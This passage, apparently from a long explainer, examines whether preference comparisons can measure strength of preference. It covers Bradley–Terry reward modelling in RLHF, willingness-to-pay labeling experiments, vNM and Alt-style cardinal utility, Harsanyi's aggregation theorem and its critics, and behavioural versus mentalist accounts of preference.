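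Suppose labelers pick an excellent answer to a medical question over an adequate one 88% of the time, and the adequate answer over a harmful one 95% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are about 2 and 3, so we can score the answers 5, 3 and 0. One model attempts a full answer, which is excellent two times in three and harmful otherwise, for an average reward of 3.3. A more cautious model always gives the adequate answer and gets 3, so training favours the riskier model. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, we would have asked the labelers whether they would accept this gamble, but here the choice between the two models depends on how often labelers slipped or disagreed.

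Real data sets seldom contain even a choice rate, because labelers usually compare each pair of answers only once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note in *ResponseRank* (2025) that fitting the formula to such data could in principle push the gaps towards infinity. The reward model avoids this largely because it gives similar answers similar rewards, so it in effect estimates a choice rate from many similar pairs.

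Kaufmann and colleagues also give the best case for the standard method. They argue that it would probably not work as well as it does if the sizes of the learned utility gaps were arbitrary. In simulations with known utilities, the gaps that a Bradley–Terry model learned had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true gaps, even when the simulated labelers never made a mistake. Many comparisons between related items can therefore carry some information about the sizes of the gaps. But in these simulations one smooth function determined every utility, and where choices were noisy, the noise depended only on the true gaps. Dissimilar options, such as a pony and a bicycle, were therefore no harder to compare than similar options with the same utility gap.

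Pooling labels from different people adds the problem that Si describes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that identical comparisons can come from populations whose welfare differs. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer another, the labels are the same as if the 60 had the strong preference and the 40 the slight one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the standard fit in effect gives too much weight to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones. The paper's alternative recovers the order of the population's average utilities if people's differences are symmetric in a certain sense.

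### Why comparisons cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a single developer who ranks whole language models and whose ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They prove that no algorithm can always find her favourite among the available models if its only data are her comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better answer to the second.
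2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1. The other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2.
3. Both developers give exactly the same comparisons, so any algorithm selects the same model for both. It is the wrong model for one of them.

The mathematics is the same as in Savage's framework when utility can differ between states, with prompts in place of states. The developer doesn't need to separate probability from utility, which was the difficulty with the woman's bets on her health. But the developer does need a common unit across prompts, and comparisons within each prompt don't provide one.

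The theorem covers comparisons that record only which answer is better, and a defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that choice rates contain more information. Whitfill and Slocum respond with two examples. In the first, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Labelers reject the worse answer nearly every time in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements the same importance. As with the boy's choice between bicycles, a near-unanimous choice shows that the comparison was easy.

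The theorem also doesn't rule out every use of rankings, since a ranking of lotteries can fix a cardinal scale. A labeler could also say whether she would rather fix the spelling error or the medical error, and enough such answers would help set a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices as a possibility for future work, but they asked about money.

The researchers hired five labelers and collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay, the most a labeler would be happy to spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Labelers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then fitted rewards so that the difference between two answers' rewards matched the stated amount. They compared this method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself without a separate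 reward model.

The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. In 90% of the 401 trials, the method using stated amounts selected a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other one, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the rates were 92% and 33%. Plain comparisons were usually enough, but stated amounts helped when each model was better on some of the prompts.

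In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied artificial judgments, and training on the exact gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than training on comparisons. This shows how much perfect cardinal data could help, although people do not provide such data.

The third experiment trained a small language model on the human judgments, and its results were more modest. The table shows how often each method favoured the answer labelers preferred, and how often the resulting model beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts.

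| Measure | DPO | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs differing in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs differing in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both methods were close to chance over all pairs, but with stated amounts the model succeeded more often on the pairs that labelers considered important. The advantage of stated amounts on the weighted measure rose from 4 to 28 percentage points when training held the model much less strongly to its starting point.

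### Is money a linear measure?

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that their method finds the best model given enough data. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $50 is exactly ten times as important as one worth $5. Bernoulli's merchant and poor man give reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose a labeler has $100 to spend and her utility is the logarithm of what she has left. Paying $9 lowers her utility by about 0.094 and paying $90 lowers it by about 2.3, which is 24 times as much for ten times the money. The dollar amounts would then understate how much more she cares about serious errors than trivial ones, the distinction the method is meant to capture. The distortion nearly disappears for sums that are tiny relative to her wealth.

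Baccelli and Mongin identify two further conditions for measuring utility through willingness to pay. The person must rank amounts of money the same way whatever else she has, and some amount of money must make up for any difference between the options. The second condition, a form of continuity, fails for a labeler who thinks no sum could compensate for advice that might kill someone, so she cannot name an amount.

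The labelers also never paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and actual payments are not very different. If labelers overstated every amount by the same proportion, only the unit would change, but overstating more for some kinds of prompt would distort the trade-offs. For some judgments in the data set, labelers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

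The three-prompt experiment partly tests this. Adding up the stated amounts predicted the labelers' overall preferences well, which would not have happened if the amounts had been badly distorted. So money seems to be a usable measure for everyday differences between chatbot answers. The experiment gives less support for using it to weigh rare and dangerous errors against common and trivial ones.

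### Other measures of strength, and doing without

Developers can also ask labelers whether one answer is slightly or much better than another. Many training methods turn these grades into numbers by rules of thumb, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) asks whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. Its method learns the size of the gap each grade represents from the data, and predicts the grades of new pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. But a standard model of this kind still measures the gaps relative to the noise in the labelers' judgments.

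Kaufmann and colleagues instead use unprompted signs of preference strength, such as how quickly labelers respond. Their method compares response times only within similar groups, such as one labeler's answers, and assigns larger gaps to pairs judged faster. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry using 61–83% as much data. But people also respond quickly when a comparison is easy. The boy would choose between the bicycles at once, and a labeler may reject a spelling error as fast as dangerous advice.

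In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) do the opposite and discard the sizes of the gaps between rewards. They modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5. GRPO converts these to about −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. GOPO uses only the order of the rewards and spaces them evenly from −2 to 2, giving −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2.

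On summarization and chat tasks, GOPO reached comparable quality in fewer training steps, and other language models usually preferred its answers. Choi and colleagues conclude that the order of the rewards is more reliable than their sizes. They also show that GOPO makes larger updates, which may explain part of its speed. Spacing the ranked answers evenly is also a choice of magnitudes, because it treats the step between any two neighbouring answers as equally important.

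Neither algorithm solves Whitfill and Slocum's problem of weighing one prompt against another. If we multiply every reward for a single prompt by ten, GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. A developer who had measured how much more a medical error matters than a spelling error would lose that information at this step unless she also changed the algorithm.

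## Whether utility numbers measure strength of preference and can be added across people

Choice rates partly reflect how hard two options are to compare, so they are an unreliable guide to how strongly someone prefers one over the other. Choices between lotteries look more promising. In the earlier example, a holiday had a utility of 1, a dinner 0.4 and nothing 0, so we might conclude that the agent prefers the holiday to the dinner by more than she prefers the dinner to nothing. If utility numbers measured strength of preference, we might also add them across people to decide what is best for a society.

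### Comparing differences with a coin toss

Baccelli and Mongin set out the derivation that led many economists to read vNM utilities as strengths of preference. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and rearranging gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The first line describes which gamble she would take. The second looks like a statement that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z.

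The inference has some intuitive appeal. Suppose she holds a ticket with an even chance of the dinner or nothing, and she may improve one of the two outcomes. She can swap the dinner for the holiday, or add the dinner to the outcome where she gets nothing. Each improvement has the same chance of making a difference, so it seems she would pick the larger one. However, the second improvement also removes all the risk, because she then gets the dinner either way. Someone who dislikes risk might choose it even if she thought it the smaller improvement.

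R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made the general objection in 1957. The vNM axioms concern only which of two lotteries an agent prefers, not how much she prefers it, and rearranging an inequality cannot add that information. As Baccelli and Mongin put it, the axioms can be read as conditions on her attitude to risk, so differences in vNM utility may reflect something about that attitude. Further axioms are needed for those differences to represent strength of preference as well.

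### Two people with the same lottery choices

Suppose Clara and David are both indifferent between £25 for sure and an even chance of £100 or nothing. A square-root utility function fits this indifference, since ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5 = √25. Suppose it also fits all their other choices between lotteries over money.

Each extra pound gives Clara less satisfaction than the one before. Her satisfaction from a sum of money is the square root of the number of pounds, so the first £25 gives her five units and the next £75 gives her only five more. She values a gamble by the average satisfaction it would give her.

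David gets the same satisfaction from every pound, so the next £75 gives him three times as much as the first £25. But he dislikes risk. He ranks gambles by the average square root of the satisfaction they might give him, so he would rather have 25 units of satisfaction for certain than an even chance of 90 or none.

Since David's satisfaction equals the number of pounds he gets, his rule ranks every gamble over money exactly as Clara's does. Someone who saw all their lottery choices could not tell them apart. The vNM scale puts £25 halfway between nothing and £100 for both of them. This matches Clara's satisfaction, but David gets only a quarter as much satisfaction from £25 as from £100.

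A defender of the vNM scale could reply that David is making a mistake, because if satisfaction is what he cares about, he has no reason to accept less of it on average. But David satisfies all four vNM axioms, so this reply needs the extra premise that a rational person is neutral towards risk in satisfaction itself. A more radical reply is that there is no real difference between Clara and David if their choices never reveal one. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether lotteries over money are the only relevant evidence, and on whether preferences are anything beyond choice.

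### The cardinal utility that is ordinal

In the late 1940s, both supporters and critics of expected utility assumed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers measured the same thing as the utility of Jevons and the other marginalists. In effect, they assumed that everyone was like Clara. *Between Worlds*, by Moscati and Zappia, credits the economist Daniel Ellsberg with first making clear, in 1954, that vNM utility is measurable only in a peculiar sense. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that Savage also warned against this confusion in 1954, and that most advocates of the theory denied that its numbers had any normative significance.

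William Baumol went further in his 1958 article "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". Econlib quotes him promising to show that, in the neoclassical economists' sense, the index is "just an ordinal measure". This seems to contradict the theorem that vNM utilities are unique except for their zero and unit.

Baccelli and Mongin resolve the contradiction by separating two meanings of "cardinal". A utility function is absolutely cardinal if we can change only its zero and unit, whatever form the representation takes. It is relatively cardinal if this limit applies only once we choose a particular form, such as ranking lotteries by average utility.

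The dinner example shows why vNM utility is only relatively cardinal. The dinner has an expected utility of 0.4, a 30% chance of the holiday has 0.3, and a 50% chance of the dinner has 0.2. Squaring these expected utilities gives 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which put the lotteries in the same order. This order is all the axioms assume, so the squared numbers still predict the agent's choices, whereas squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging gave wrong predictions earlier. On the new scale the dinner has a value of 0.16 and the holiday 1, so the two steps are 0.16 and 0.84 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. To calculate a lottery's value from these numbers, we take their square roots, average them and square the result. This is less convenient than a simple average, but it describes the agent's preferences equally well.

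Baumol's side in the 1950s was therefore right that the theorem represents only an order, and its opponents were right that deciding to use averages constrains the numbers much more than an ordinary ranking of sure outcomes does. Economists who thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought back the marginalists' measurable satisfaction were mistaken, because we choose to use averages, and that choice is not evidence of what the agent feels.

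### Taking preference differences as data

We could distinguish Clara from David by asking each of them whether going from nothing to £25 is a bigger improvement than going from £25 to £100. Pareto mentioned such comparisons in his *Manual* but set them aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a person who can make them has a cardinal utility function. His proof was faulty, but the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936.

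In 1926, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had already written down axioms for comparing "displacements" from one bundle of goods to another. Dimand (2023), in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, calls this a pioneering axiomatization of utility theory. Baccelli and Mongin regard it as formal notation without a proper axiomatic treatment, so they credit Alt instead.

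In Alt's approach, the basic data are comparisons between pairs of options. The agent ranks the change from x to w against the change from z to y. Three of the usual conditions are easy to state:

1. The agent can rank any two changes, and her ranking is transitive.
2. Reversing two changes reverses their order. If going from nothing to £25 is a bigger improvement than going from £25 to £50, then losing the first £25 is a bigger loss than losing the second.
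3. Changes add up. If each of two successive changes is at least as large as its counterpart in another pair, then the first two together are at least as large as the second two together.

With some technical conditions that ensure there are enough options to compare, these give a utility function u such that the change from x to w ranks at least as high as the change from z to y exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z). We build the scale by finding changes that rank equally. Clara reports that going from nothing to £25, from £25 to £100 and from £100 to £225 are equal improvements, so her utility rises with the square root of the amount. David's equal improvements are from nothing to £25, from £25 to £50 and from £50 to £75, so his utility rises in proportion to the amount.

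This scale is also only relatively cardinal. Suppose four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we replace these with 1, 2, 4 and 8, the equal differences become equal ratios, and we can represent the same comparisons by dividing instead of subtracting. But the axioms are now about the size of changes, so a statement about utility differences describes preferences that the agent has reported herself.

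Most economists were unwilling to use such reports because they rest on introspection rather than choice. In 1955, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" in many areas of economics. But they thought choices would be better evidence, and suggested three ways to get it. We could see how much money someone would pay to replace one thing with another, how much work she would do to make the same replacement, or which of two exchanges she would choose.

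Suppes and Winet illustrate an exchange with a housewife who has a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, they infer that she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster by more than she prefers the blender to the waxer.

Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most promising way to base cardinal utility on choice. One difficulty is that an exchange might make her worse off, in which case she would rather keep what she has. An experimenter could force her to choose one of two bad exchanges, as experimenters often put people in artificial situations. Alternatively, the rule about reversing changes lets us infer her answer from a choice between two good exchanges. (Suppes and Winet's own theorem cannot do this, because it treats a gain and the corresponding loss as equal in size. Suppes and his colleagues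 later published axioms that avoid this problem.)

Another weakness of the exchange method is that, to infer a preference difference, we must assume that the value of each appliance doesn't depend on the other, just as the inference from lotteries assumed that risk didn't matter. Trading the toaster leaves the housewife with a waffle iron and a waxer, while trading the waxer leaves her with a toaster and a blender, so her choice shows only which pair she prefers. She might choose the toaster and blender because they make a good breakfast together, even if the waffle iron would be the bigger improvement on its own. The exchange method could still distinguish Clara from David, since it involves no risk, but only if the goods neither complement nor replace each other.

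Suppes also tried to measure utility differences with gambles, in an experiment with Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel. They needed an event that people thought was equally likely to happen or not, and had no feelings about. Coins and ordinary dice did not work, because people preferred heads to tails or odd numbers to even ones. They settled on a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces, and offered gambles for a few cents. Suppes later acknowledged that the results were inconclusive. With clearer results, the researchers would have had each person's vNM utilities, but they still could not have distinguished someone like Clara from someone like David.

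### Robbins and comparisons between people

Even if we knew one person's preference differences perfectly, we would not know how they compare with someone else's. Economists needed such comparisons to answer questions of justice. Edgeworth and the American economist Irving Fisher held that a just tax should take the same amount of utility from each taxpayer, and Dimand points out that this principle can justify a progressive income tax only if we can compare utility between people. Fisher and Frisch tried to measure how quickly the marginal utility of money falls. They looked for a class of goods whose marginal utility did not depend on what else people consumed, but never found a method that could settle how to tax people.

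In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists have no scientific basis for comparing different people's satisfactions. We can observe that one person prefers a pool to a library and another prefers the library, but no observation shows whose satisfaction would be greater. Introspection doesn't help, since each person can observe only their own feelings. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, and that politics depends on them. He thought the comparisons assume that people have a similar capacity for satisfaction, and he regarded this assumption as an ethical principle rather than a finding. In 1938 he illustrated this with a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principles because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but did not think he could prove him wrong scientifically.

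Edgeworth proposed a natural unit of utility, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. If every such increase counts as one unit for everyone, we can add the units across people. *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (Ng 1997) argues against what Ng describes as a strong bias among modern economists in favour of ordinalism and against interpersonal comparison. Ng had explored a unit like Edgeworth's in earlier work. Robbins's objection applies here too, because someone who notices finer gradations of pleasure than her neighbour will count for more in the total, and the decision to count her that way is an ethical one.

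### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises about lotteries. Suppose a planner ranks lotteries by how good they are for society, and the following conditions hold.

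1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. The planner's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and everyone else ranks it at least as high as the second, the planner prefers it too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

Harsanyi's theorem says that the planner's utility is then a weighted sum of everyone's vNM utilities,

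V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + c,

where c is a constant and every weight is positive. None of the premises mentions adding utilities across people.

A small example shows why the sum appears. A town with two residents, Ana and Ben, can build a pool, a library, a park or nothing. The table gives vNM utilities for both residents and the planner.

| | Ana | Ben | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
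| Pool | 1 | 0 | a |
| Library | 0 | 1 | b |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.3 | ? |

1. Consider a lottery with a 60% chance of the pool, a 30% chance of the library and a 10% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.6 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben.
2. Ana and Ben are therefore both indifferent between this lottery and the park. By the Pareto principle, so is the planner.
3. The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the lottery is worth 0.6a + 0.3b to her. The park must be worth the same, which is a times Ana's utility plus b times Ben's.

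The same argument works for any other project. If a project gives Ana 0.8 and Ben 0.7, no lottery of this kind can match it, because the chances of the pool and the library would add up to 150%. But an even chance of the project or nothing gives them 0.4 and 0.35, which a lottery can match. Ana prefers the pool to nothing and Ben is indifferent, so the planner must also prefer the pool, which makes Ana's weight positive. Ben's weight is positive for the same reason, using the library.

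Critics have questioned the second and third premises. Suppose a and b are equal, so the planner ranks the pool and the library equally. By independence, she must then rank a coin toss between them no higher than building the pool. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss seems fairer because it gives both residents a chance.

The Pareto principle can also conflict with a concern for equality. The coin toss between the pool and the library gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. So does a coin toss between nothing and a sports hall that has a utility of 1 for both of them. The principle therefore requires the planner to be indifferent between the two tosses. But the first always leaves one resident with a utility of 1 and the other with 0, while the second always leaves them equally well off. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself has a reason to prefer the second,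 and so to reject the principle when outcomes are uncertain.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine what the weights should be. Equal weights mean nothing without a common unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities, since doubling all of Ana's utilities would halve her weight. The theorem does not answer Robbins, because the planner's ranking fixes the trade-off between Ana and Ben. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, even if everything else in Harsanyi's argument succeeds.

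Harsanyi gave another argument for equal weights. He asked what an observer would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society and would take on that person's preferences. If she follows the vNM axioms, she would rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. But she first has to compare being Ana in a town with a pool to being Ben in a town with a library, the kind of comparison that Robbins thought had no scientific basis.

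### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that even with suitable weights, Harsanyi's total is a sum of vNM utilities, while utilitarians want a sum of well-being. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen as writing that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

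Suppose Harsanyi's planner can either give two people £25 each or give £81 to one of them and nothing to the other. If both have square-root vNM utility and equal weights, the totals are 5 + 5 = 10 and 9 + 0 = 9, so she chooses the equal division. If both people are like Clara, this also produces more satisfaction. If both are like David, the equal division produces 50 units of satisfaction and the unequal one produces 81. The planner then chooses the division that produces less satisfaction, which Bentham would not have done. She behaves like a prioritarian, someone who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

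Weymark added that the linear form is a matter of convention, so whether the planner appears to add utilities depends on how we choose to represent preferences. Since vNM utility is only relatively cardinal, we could represent Ana's and Ben's preferences by the squares of their expected utilities. The planner's ranking would stay the same, but her formula would now add up the square roots of these numbers.

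Sen asked why we should describe a weighted sum of vNM utilities as welfare. Harsanyi never directly answered this question. He replied that Sen would have us choose policies by such a sum while refusing to call the utilities welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

### Two replies on Harsanyi's behalf

Greaves argues that Sen's question has no definite answer because the word "well-being" was not precise enough. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It is clear what makes one cube bigger than another, but "twice as big" could refer to its side, the area of its faces or its volume. Similarly, people before the 1940s could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of "well-being" did not determine a single way to measure how much better. On this view,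 Harsanyi gave a vague word a more precise meaning, as physicists did when they had to distinguish two kinds of mass because of relativity, rather than confusing vNM utility with well-being. He then proved that utilitarianism in this sense follows from his premises.

Her case depends partly on how hard it is to specify another scale. If well-being is happiness, we could count the distinguishable levels between two states, or use whatever quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. But there may be many more distinguishable levels between two very happy states than between two miserable ones that seem equally far apart, so the count might be a poor measure of how much a change matters. The vNM scale has the advantage of reflecting how people weigh one change against another when they face risks.

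This reply works best if people cannot make detailed comparisons of preference differences. Greaves relies on some such comparisons, for example that £100 usually improves a poor person's life more than a comfortable person's. If Clara and David can consistently say which changes are larger, as Alt's axioms require, then each of them has a scale that doesn't depend on lotteries, and David's doesn't match his vNM utilities. Greaves could still say that the ordinary meaning of "well-being" favours neither scale. But a utilitarian who cared about the satisfaction David reports would have no reason to accept Harsanyi's sum.

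Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of well-being and try to meet it. They start with a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, however she measures it. They then assume she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. From this and some technical assumptions, they prove that each person's vNM utility must measure that person's well-being, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

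1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's ranking of sure outcomes follows a weighted sum of vNM utilities. By assumption, it also follows the sum of well-being.
2. Suppose one outcome gives Ana one more unit of well-being than another and gives Ben one less. The total is the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and the weighted sum of vNM utilities must be the same too.
3. The extra unit must therefore raise Ana's weighted vNM utility by as much as losing a unit lowers Ben's. This holds wherever they start, so a unit of well-being always adds the same amount of vNM utility. The two scales can differ only in zero and unit.

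Any other planner who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, even if she didn't start as a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this argument better than assuming that vNM utility measures preference differences, which would assume what Sen disputes.

But their key assumption is false for a society of people like David. Suppose two such people can share £100 equally, or either of them can have it all. Total satisfaction is 100 in each case, so the utilitarian is indifferent between the three. Since √100 is 10, Harsanyi's formula values each unequal outcome at 10 times the weight of the person who gets the money, so the two weights must be equal. But the formula then values the equal division at about 14 times this weight, since √50 + √50 is about 14. It therefore cannot match the utilitarian's indifference, so no extension of her ranking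 satisfies the conditions.

She would have to give something up. For example, if she ranked lotteries by the average of total satisfaction, she would violate the Pareto principle. If two people could each have £30 for sure, or a single coin toss that pays each of them £100 or nothing, she would choose the coin toss because its average total satisfaction is 100, against 60 for the sure £30. But both of them would prefer the £30. Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem therefore gives utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions a reason to treat vNM utility as well-being. It does not show that people's attitudes to risk match their well-being, and someone who thinks people like David exist can take it as an argument against combining utilitarianism with those conditions.

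Greaves objects to Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof. If "well-being" has no precise meaning apart from lotteries, she argues, then their independent measure is only uninterpreted mathematics, and a theorem about it cannot settle what the word means. Neither reply justifies giving everyone's well-being equal weight. Greaves sets the question aside. Fleurbaey and Mongin assume that their utilitarian can compare well-being between people, but their theorem still allows other planners to count one person's well-being more than another's.

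## Whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind

Clara, who gets less satisfaction from each extra pound, and David, who simply dislikes risk, make the same choices between lotteries. Whether they have the same preferences depends on whether preferences are only patterns of choice or states of mind that help produce choices.

### The two views

On the behavioural view, a buyer prefers rice to beans if she chooses rice, or would choose it, when she could have beans instead. Her preference is the pattern in her choices, not its cause. On the mentalist view, her preference is a state of mind. It leads her to take a particular bag from the shelf only when combined with a belief, such as that the bag contains rice.

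*Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) defends the view that preferences are states of mind. It defines a preference as an agent's ranking of one option against another, as she understands them, based on everything she considers relevant to the choice. This is broader than everyday usage, in which someone may prefer to stay in bed but get up because she promised to.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates the behavioural view from two other things called revealed preference theory. One is a set of methods, such as Afriat's for constructing a utility function from purchases. The other is a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. An economist can use the methods and follow the rule without holding the behavioural view. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economists with archaeologists,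 whose evidence is broken pots but whose theories are about how people lived. Similarly, purchases could be an economist's only evidence for a ranking in the buyer's mind.

### Choice depends on belief

In earlier work, Hausman used the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to show that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the agent believes. Romeo finds Juliet drugged, believes she is dead, and drinks poison. He could have lived with her, and he preferred that to death, but he thought it was impossible.

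Inferring preferences from less tragic mistakes also leads to bad predictions. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado. An economist who recorded a preference for wasabi would wrongly expect Sam to eat it again. Demand theory avoids the problem by assuming that buyers know what they are buying. In theories like Savage's, predicting a choice requires both a probability function and a utility function. Beck argues that this would make no sense if the utility function were itself a description of choices.

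Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses how to vote but not who wins, and we explain her vote by her preference among the possible winners. Game theory likewise assigns each player utilities for outcomes that depend on what other players do. If people had preferences only among options they had chosen between, they would have no preferences among these outcomes.

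A behaviourist can reply that the voter would choose her candidate if the decision were hers alone, and that Romeo would have chosen life with Juliet if he had known she was alive. Both replies are plausible, but they redefine preferences as patterns in hypothetical choices, and we can identify the relevant choices only by specifying what the agent would believe. The argument from belief therefore refutes the claim that observed choices are enough to determine preferences, but it is compatible with a behavioural view that makes some use of beliefs.

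### Choice from commitment

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes choose something other than what they want for themselves. In one story, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy politely invites his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. The polite boy complains that this is unfair, but admits he would have taken the small one. His friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small apple.

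The polite boy wanted the large apple and would have given it up only out of politeness, so his friend would be right only if a preference were whatever a person would choose. Sen called this kind of choice commitment, which means choosing an option that one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option. He contrasted it with sympathy, where one person's welfare depends on another's. A boy who enjoyed seeing his friend eat the large apple would not have complained.

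The story is a strong objection to measuring people's welfare by their choices, but a weaker one to the behavioural view as an account of preference. On Hausman's definition, the polite boy's preferences include his concern for manners, so he does prefer taking the small apple to taking the large one. His friend overlooks that taking the small apple is a different option from being left with it.

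### What counts as the same option

In another example, which Sen gave in 1993, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. If there had been two, he would have taken one. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but not if taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two.

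The available options can also change what someone believes. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she would learn something about her host from the offer.

Dietrich and List discuss a version of the dinner in which the guest takes the medium-sized apple when there are three, but the small one when the large one is gone. He may be following a rule of politeness or seeking approval, or he may have complicated preferences about combinations of apples and circumstances. These explanations fit the same choices but attribute different states of mind to him, so they predict different answers if we ask him for his reasons, and perhaps different behaviour elsewhere.

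The philosopher John Broome showed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that whether a person's preferences form a cycle can depend on how the options are described. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the climb. Maurice can break this cycle by treating staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone climbing as different options.

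As with Allais's choices, if we allow every such distinction, any behaviour will maximize some utility function. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, while the colour of the front door probably would not. Under this rule, some behaviour can violate the consistency conditions again, but applying it requires a judgment about what people can reasonably care about, which a record of choices doesn't contain.

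Distinguishing Maurice's alternatives by what else he could have done creates a further problem for the behavioural view. Offered two options at a time, he prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. By transitivity, he must prefer staying at home when he could have gone to Rome over staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He can never choose between these two, because each requires a different set of options. Letting him pick which set to face would not help, because in picking the set with Rome he would also have turned down mountaineering.

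Broome called preferences like this non-practical. A mentalist can easily make sense of them, because Maurice may feel better about one stay at home than the other. If a preference is only what someone would choose, it is unclear what Maurice's preference between the two could be, yet a complete ranking of his options must include it. This objection is harder to answer than the one about Romeo, because correcting Maurice's beliefs would not make the choice possible.

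### The argument from scientific practice

Dietrich and List give a more general argument for mentalism, based on how scientists treat other things they cannot observe directly.

1. Our best theories of economic decisions include relations and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we provisionally accept that whatever our best theories are committed to is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
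3. Economics is a normal science.

They conclude that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Physicists' standard theory of particles included the Higgs boson long before anyone detected it, and few people doubt that electrons exist, although we see only their traces. An economist who relies on a theory of preferences but calls preferences a useful fiction applies a stricter standard than physicists do.

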